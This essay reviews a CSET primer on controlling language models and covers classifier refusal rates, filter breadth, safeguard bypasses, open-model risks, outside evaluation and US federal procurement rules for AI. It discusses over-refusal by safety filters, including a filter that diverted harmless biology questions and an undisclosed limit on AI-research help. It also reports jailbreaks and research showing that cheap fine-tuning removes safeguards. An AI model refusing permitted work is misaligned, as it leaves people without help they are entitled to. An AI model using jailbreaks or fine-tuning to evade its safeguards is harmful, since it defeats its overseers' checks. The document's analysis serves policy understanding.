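There are two reasons to be cautious about the low refusal rates. The increase of 0.38 percentage points corresponds to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. An average over all traffic also doesn't show whether the extra refusals are concentrated in particular subjects. If 1% of conversations were about chemistry and all the extra refusals fell on them, the same overall increase would mean refusing another 38% of chemistry conversations. The real effect was surely smaller, but Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for chemistry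 questions.

The primer also cautions that no control can guarantee safety, and that caution has held up well. Anthropic put a version of its 2025 system online for a week and invited the public to break it. The system held for five days before four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Claude Fable 5 complicates the comparison further because Anthropic deliberately made its filters broad. When they detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a suspected attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that the filters would catch harmless requests. That rate is far higher than 0.05%, but a session can contain many requests, and these filters covered many more subjects.

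At first, Fable 5's filter sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses and retrained the filter, which cut diverted biology requests by about 85%. Most questions about lab results or symptoms now reach Fable 5, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

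The founder of a company that routes requests among AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the broad filters, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The primer's metaphor mixes up how precise a filter can be with how cautiously a developer sets it. A company with a fairly precise filter may still block many harmless requests if it thinks a single miss would be disastrous. The primer also presents refusals and warnings as the alternatives to an ordinary answer, whereas Fable 5's users usually got a good answer from a weaker model, Opus. This is a gentler outcome, provided that users know about it, because they can't report a wrongful restriction they can't see. Anthropic told users when a request went to Opus. At first it also limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced AI models, which it disclosed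 in the model's system card but not to the users affected. After an outcry, it apologised and promised to make that safeguard visible, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

### Open and private models

The primer treats the dispute over open models fairly. It explains that people who download a model may fine-tune it carelessly or maliciously, and that some developers of open models have fewer resources for safety or different views about guardrails. But open models also let researchers outside the big companies experiment freely. The primer adds that private models aren't always easier to control, since the most advanced ones may have abilities that call for new safeguards.

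The primer could have been clearer about which controls remain after someone downloads a model. Filters, monitoring and the developer's system prompt run outside the model, so a downloaded copy lacks them unless its new owner adds them. Safety training stays in the parameters, but O'Brien and colleagues found that attackers can undo it much more easily than they can restore knowledge a model never learned. For an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material from the training data is therefore probably the most durable control the developer has.

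In its discussion of open models, the primer also cites research showing that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. The research applies to some private models too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a private model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its API. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents and was enough to remove its safeguards.

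Fable 5 is good evidence for the primer's point that private models can be hard to control. Soon after the launch, someone found a way around its safeguards, the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access. The model returned on July 1 with a new filter that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The episode also shows the main advantage of a private model, which is that its developer can recall and repair it. No developer can do this with the copies of an open model. Anthropic could also give selected cybersecurity organisations the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters, under the name Mythos 5.

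A competitor can copy a private model by training its own model on the private model's answers, so the division between open and private models is less secure than it looks. Anthropic worries that others could release such copies without safeguards. It has an obvious commercial reason to object to copying, but the safety concern is still plausible.

Open models are still useful for research. O'Brien and colleagues could test their filtering by attacking the models' parameters directly, which outsiders can't do with Fable 5.

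### What outsiders can check

The primer concludes that people outside the leading companies can hardly judge how well the controls work. Companies now publish more, but the figures for Constitutional Classifiers come from Anthropic's own staff. Outside testing is also limited, because a clean result means only that the testers found no way through in the time they had. Before Fable 5's launch, an external bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The bypass that led to the export controls came to light anyway.

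In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the relevant information is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and share their conclusions.

Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Without that right, readers couldn't tell whether a redaction was reasonable or just convenient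 for Anthropic.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that a good evaluation depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She may have a conflict of interest, since Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It writes that evaluators need to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess.

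The primer's criticism is therefore out of date for a few chosen evaluators but still largely correct for everyone else. METR's work for Anthropic is also about the risks of very capable models, so a health official may learn little from it about how often a chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question or tells a patient the wrong dose.

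## Who used the primer, and whether it helps with a real policy decision

Searches for the primer's title, authors and DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) turn up no reviews or criticism and only one listing outside CSET's website. That listing is *Controlling Large Language Models*, an entry in the Digital Government Hub, an online library for people who run public services. It has two short paragraphs, one largely in CSET's own words and one listing the three harms and four methods, and doesn't assess the primer's quality. The Hub also has ties to CSET, since Georgetown University's Beeck Center runs it and CSET hosted a series of roundtables on government AI with the Beeck Center in 2024.

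CSET has given the primer little publicity. Neither its 2023 nor its 2024 annual report mentions the primer, though the 2023 omission may only be because the primer came out that December. The 2024 report does link to part 1 of CSET's later series on language models as one of that year's four most widely read pieces. So a basic explanation of LLMs had a large audience, but many of those readers seem to have gone to the later series.

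At least one government report used that series. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, published in July 2024 by NTIA, a branch of the US Commerce Department, cites part 3 in an endnote about AI systems escaping human control. NTIA quotes it as evidence that AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools, were mostly too unreliable for real use. That was reasonable in 2024 but is wrong now, so the report could still give policymakers an outdated description of the technology.

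The primer's influence is unknown, since people could have used it without the searches finding any sign of it. CSET counted over 300 briefings in 2023 and "hundreds" in 2024, and these leave few public traces. Its newsletter had more than 12,000 subscribers by the end of 2024. An aide who reads a primer before drafting a question for a hearing has no reason to cite it. The searches also didn't cover reports by the Government Accountability Office or the Congressional Research Service, university syllabuses or newspaper archives. Citations are hard to count too, because the Hub's listing leaves the word "Outputs" out of the title.

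### CSET's second explainer

The clearest case of a later publication relying on the primer is CSET's own second explainer, published in March 2024. In it, Thomas Woodside and Helen Toner refer readers to "an earlier CSET primer" for information on filters and focus on fine-tuning.

Woodside and Toner organise their post around the problems with a model that has only been pre-trained. Such a model may add "(2 points)" to the question about France's capital, repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, invent academic references or help someone launder money. It also has no information about a company's internal documents. Readers therefore see the problems before the methods developers use to try to fix them. The primer instead gives a general list of harms and then goes through the stages of development.

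The second explainer is also better on why reinforcement learning for language needs a reward model. A program can count a win as success in the board game Go, or measure progress towards the next gate in a drone race, but nobody can write a formula for following instructions without causing harm. Ji and colleagues mention Go too, but they don't explain this difference. Woodside and Toner warn that a model trained for approval may produce answers that "merely seem good to human raters", a danger for which the primer cites the wrong paper. They also give the steps of Constitutional AI in the right order, including the earlier use of human feedback.

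Woodside and Toner's main argument, that "predicting the next word" is an incomplete description of most LLMs in use, depends mainly on reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning still teaches a model to predict text, but reinforcement learning teaches it to get a high score, as in the earlier example about cooked rice. They could have added that the model still writes one token at a time, since a newcomer might otherwise think fine-tuning replaces this process.

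Woodside and Toner's explainer, the second of the two, is the better choice for an aide who has to judge a company's statement that it "trained the model to be safe". The primer is better for someone deciding where a rule could apply, because the second explainer doesn't cover the editing of pre-training data or the dispute over open models, and it mentions filters only briefly. The primer's endnotes also make it more useful to someone who has to defend a claim in writing.

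### Whether briefing officials changes what they do

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini reported experiments with 2,150 municipalities. In one, they invited randomly chosen mayors to a short session about research on reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to get more people to pay on time. When they surveyed the municipalities more than a year later, the session had made municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters, which is a large effect for so little effort.

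A written brief seems to do less. For *What Difference Does a Policy Brief Make?* (2012), Penelope Beynon and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to read either one of three versions of a brief on agriculture and child nutrition or an unrelated brief. The nutrition brief helped readers without an opinion form one that matched the evidence, but it did little to change the minds of those who already had a view.

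More recently, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI policy organisation to email more than 7,300 US state legislators about AI, and measured whether the legislators' offices clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Emails with expert information attracted more interest than a plain message about the organisation, but emails that told a story did about as well as those with expert information. This experiment is the closest of these to the primer's subject, though it didn't measure whether the emails affected policy decisions.

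The Brazilian result probably doesn't carry over to the primer. The mayors learned about one inexpensive action they could take themselves, while Ji and colleagues describe four groups of methods that only AI developers can apply, and make no recommendations. The nutrition experiment is a closer comparison because it measured beliefs, and it gives some reason for optimism because many officials in 2023 had no settled view about how reward models or output filters work.

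*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), by Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos, followed up 73 trials in which US cities had tested changes to their letters and other messages to residents. The cities later adopted only 27% of the tested changes, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict which ones. Adoption was much more common when the city had already been sending the message before the trial. If this holds for other kinds of policy, an explainer is more likely to matter when an official already has a form, a contract or a questionnaire to apply it to.

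### A test case: buying a language model for a federal agency

US agencies now have such paperwork. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which appears in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Its stated purpose is to keep agencies from buying models that sacrifice accuracy to ideological agendas. It sets two conditions:

- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
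- **Ideological neutrality.** A model must be nonpartisan, and its developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order came nineteen months after the primer, and there is no sign that the two are connected. The order is a useful test of the primer because an official has to read technical disclosures and decide whether a product qualifies.

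The details are in the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (December 11, 2025). The rules cover every LLM an agency buys, except for national security systems and models acquired under a free open-source licence, where the office only encourages similar care. Agencies must always ask the vendor for four things and may ask for more if the planned use calls for it, but they should avoid demanding model weights (the trained parameters) where practical.

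| Information from the vendor | Request | Nearest stage in the primer | What the primer would tell an official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Always | None | That developers combine such policies with technical controls, but not how to check enforcement |
| Model, system or data card (a summary of training, risks and test scores) | Always | All | Where each training step belongs, but not what the scores mean |
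| User guides | Always | None | Nothing |
| A way to report bad outputs | Always | Filters and monitoring | Why developers depend on user reports |
| Steps affecting factual accuracy | If needed | Training methods | Very little |
| System prompts | If needed | None | Nothing |
| Types of output that filters restrict | If needed | Filters | How the filters work and that they may block harmless text, but not how often |
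| Red-teaming for bias | If needed | Filters | What red-teaming is, but mainly as a search for jailbreaks |
| Training abroad, or changes made to satisfy foreign or state rules | If needed | Any | Which stages to ask about |
| Bias tests and benchmark scores | If needed | None | That researchers have found political bias in models, but not how to test for it |
| Controls the customer can adjust, or features that cite sources | If needed | Filters, in part | That customers can add filters |
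| Changes by a reseller | If needed | Fine-tuning and filters | Why the product may behave differently from the developer's model |

The primer would help most by mentioning two kinds of document that the budget office's memo doesn't include among its examples: the guidelines for people who rank answers and the written principles of Constitutional AI. If a developer had deliberately given a model a political slant, these documents would be an obvious place to look. The memo's examples aren't exhaustive, and the order itself mentions a model's "specifications", so an official who had read the primer could reasonably ask for both.

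The primer would also help an official think about where a fault came from. One of the order's examples is an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when users asked for pictures, which the order attributes to the model's training. An official who had read the primer would know that a model that rewrites users' requests could lead to the same kind of picture. This matters for a contract because a vendor can change a rewriting step much faster than it can retrain a model. If the product came through a reseller, the official would also know to ask who controls that step.

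Test results are much harder. The budget office suggests pairs of prompts on political topics. Suppose a vendor uses 500 pairs, each asking for a conservative argument and a matching liberal one, and the model refuses 6% of the conservative requests and 4% of the liberal ones. These figures are invented. If the two sets are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.06 \times 0.94}{500} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

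or 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the true gap therefore runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so the test can't establish that the model treats the two sides differently. It can't establish that it treats them equally either. The vendor would need roughly 1,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of two points. And counting refusals would miss a model that answers both requests but writes one of the arguments badly.

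The primer doesn't explain how to measure a language model's political orientation. One endnote cites a 2023 paper by Jochen Hartmann and colleagues whose title describes ChatGPT's orientation as "pro-environmental, left-libertarian".

The primer's gap on false statements is a problem for the truth-seeking condition. The budget office notes that this condition will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same must be true of many routine purchases. For these, the official would need to know how a model can retrieve information from reliable documents and be tested against known answers.

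Even a well-informed official would depend heavily on what the vendor chose to report. An article in Lawfare criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate their own performance. Its claim that the administration gave existing contracts a "free pass" is too strong, because the memo tells agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

A newer contract clause partly addresses the complaint about self-evaluation. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, put it into effect on October 19, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may now run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness and safety (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The clause mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles"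 and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. Vendors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful.

The primer's stages help officials apply the seven-day rule. A retrained filter or another round of fine-tuning could make the product more biased, even though an official might expect a notice only when the vendor switches to a new model.

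The primer's vocabulary is less useful for the clause's rules on open models. GSA distinguishes fully open models, whose training data and code are public along with their parameters, from open-weight models, which are released without the data and code. Llama 2 would be open-weight, since Meta released the parameters but not the training data. Contractors don't have to pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to suppliers of fully open models, but Will reports that this exception doesn't cover open-weight models. Ji and colleagues use "open" for both, so an official relying on the primer could easily apply the exception to an open-weight model.
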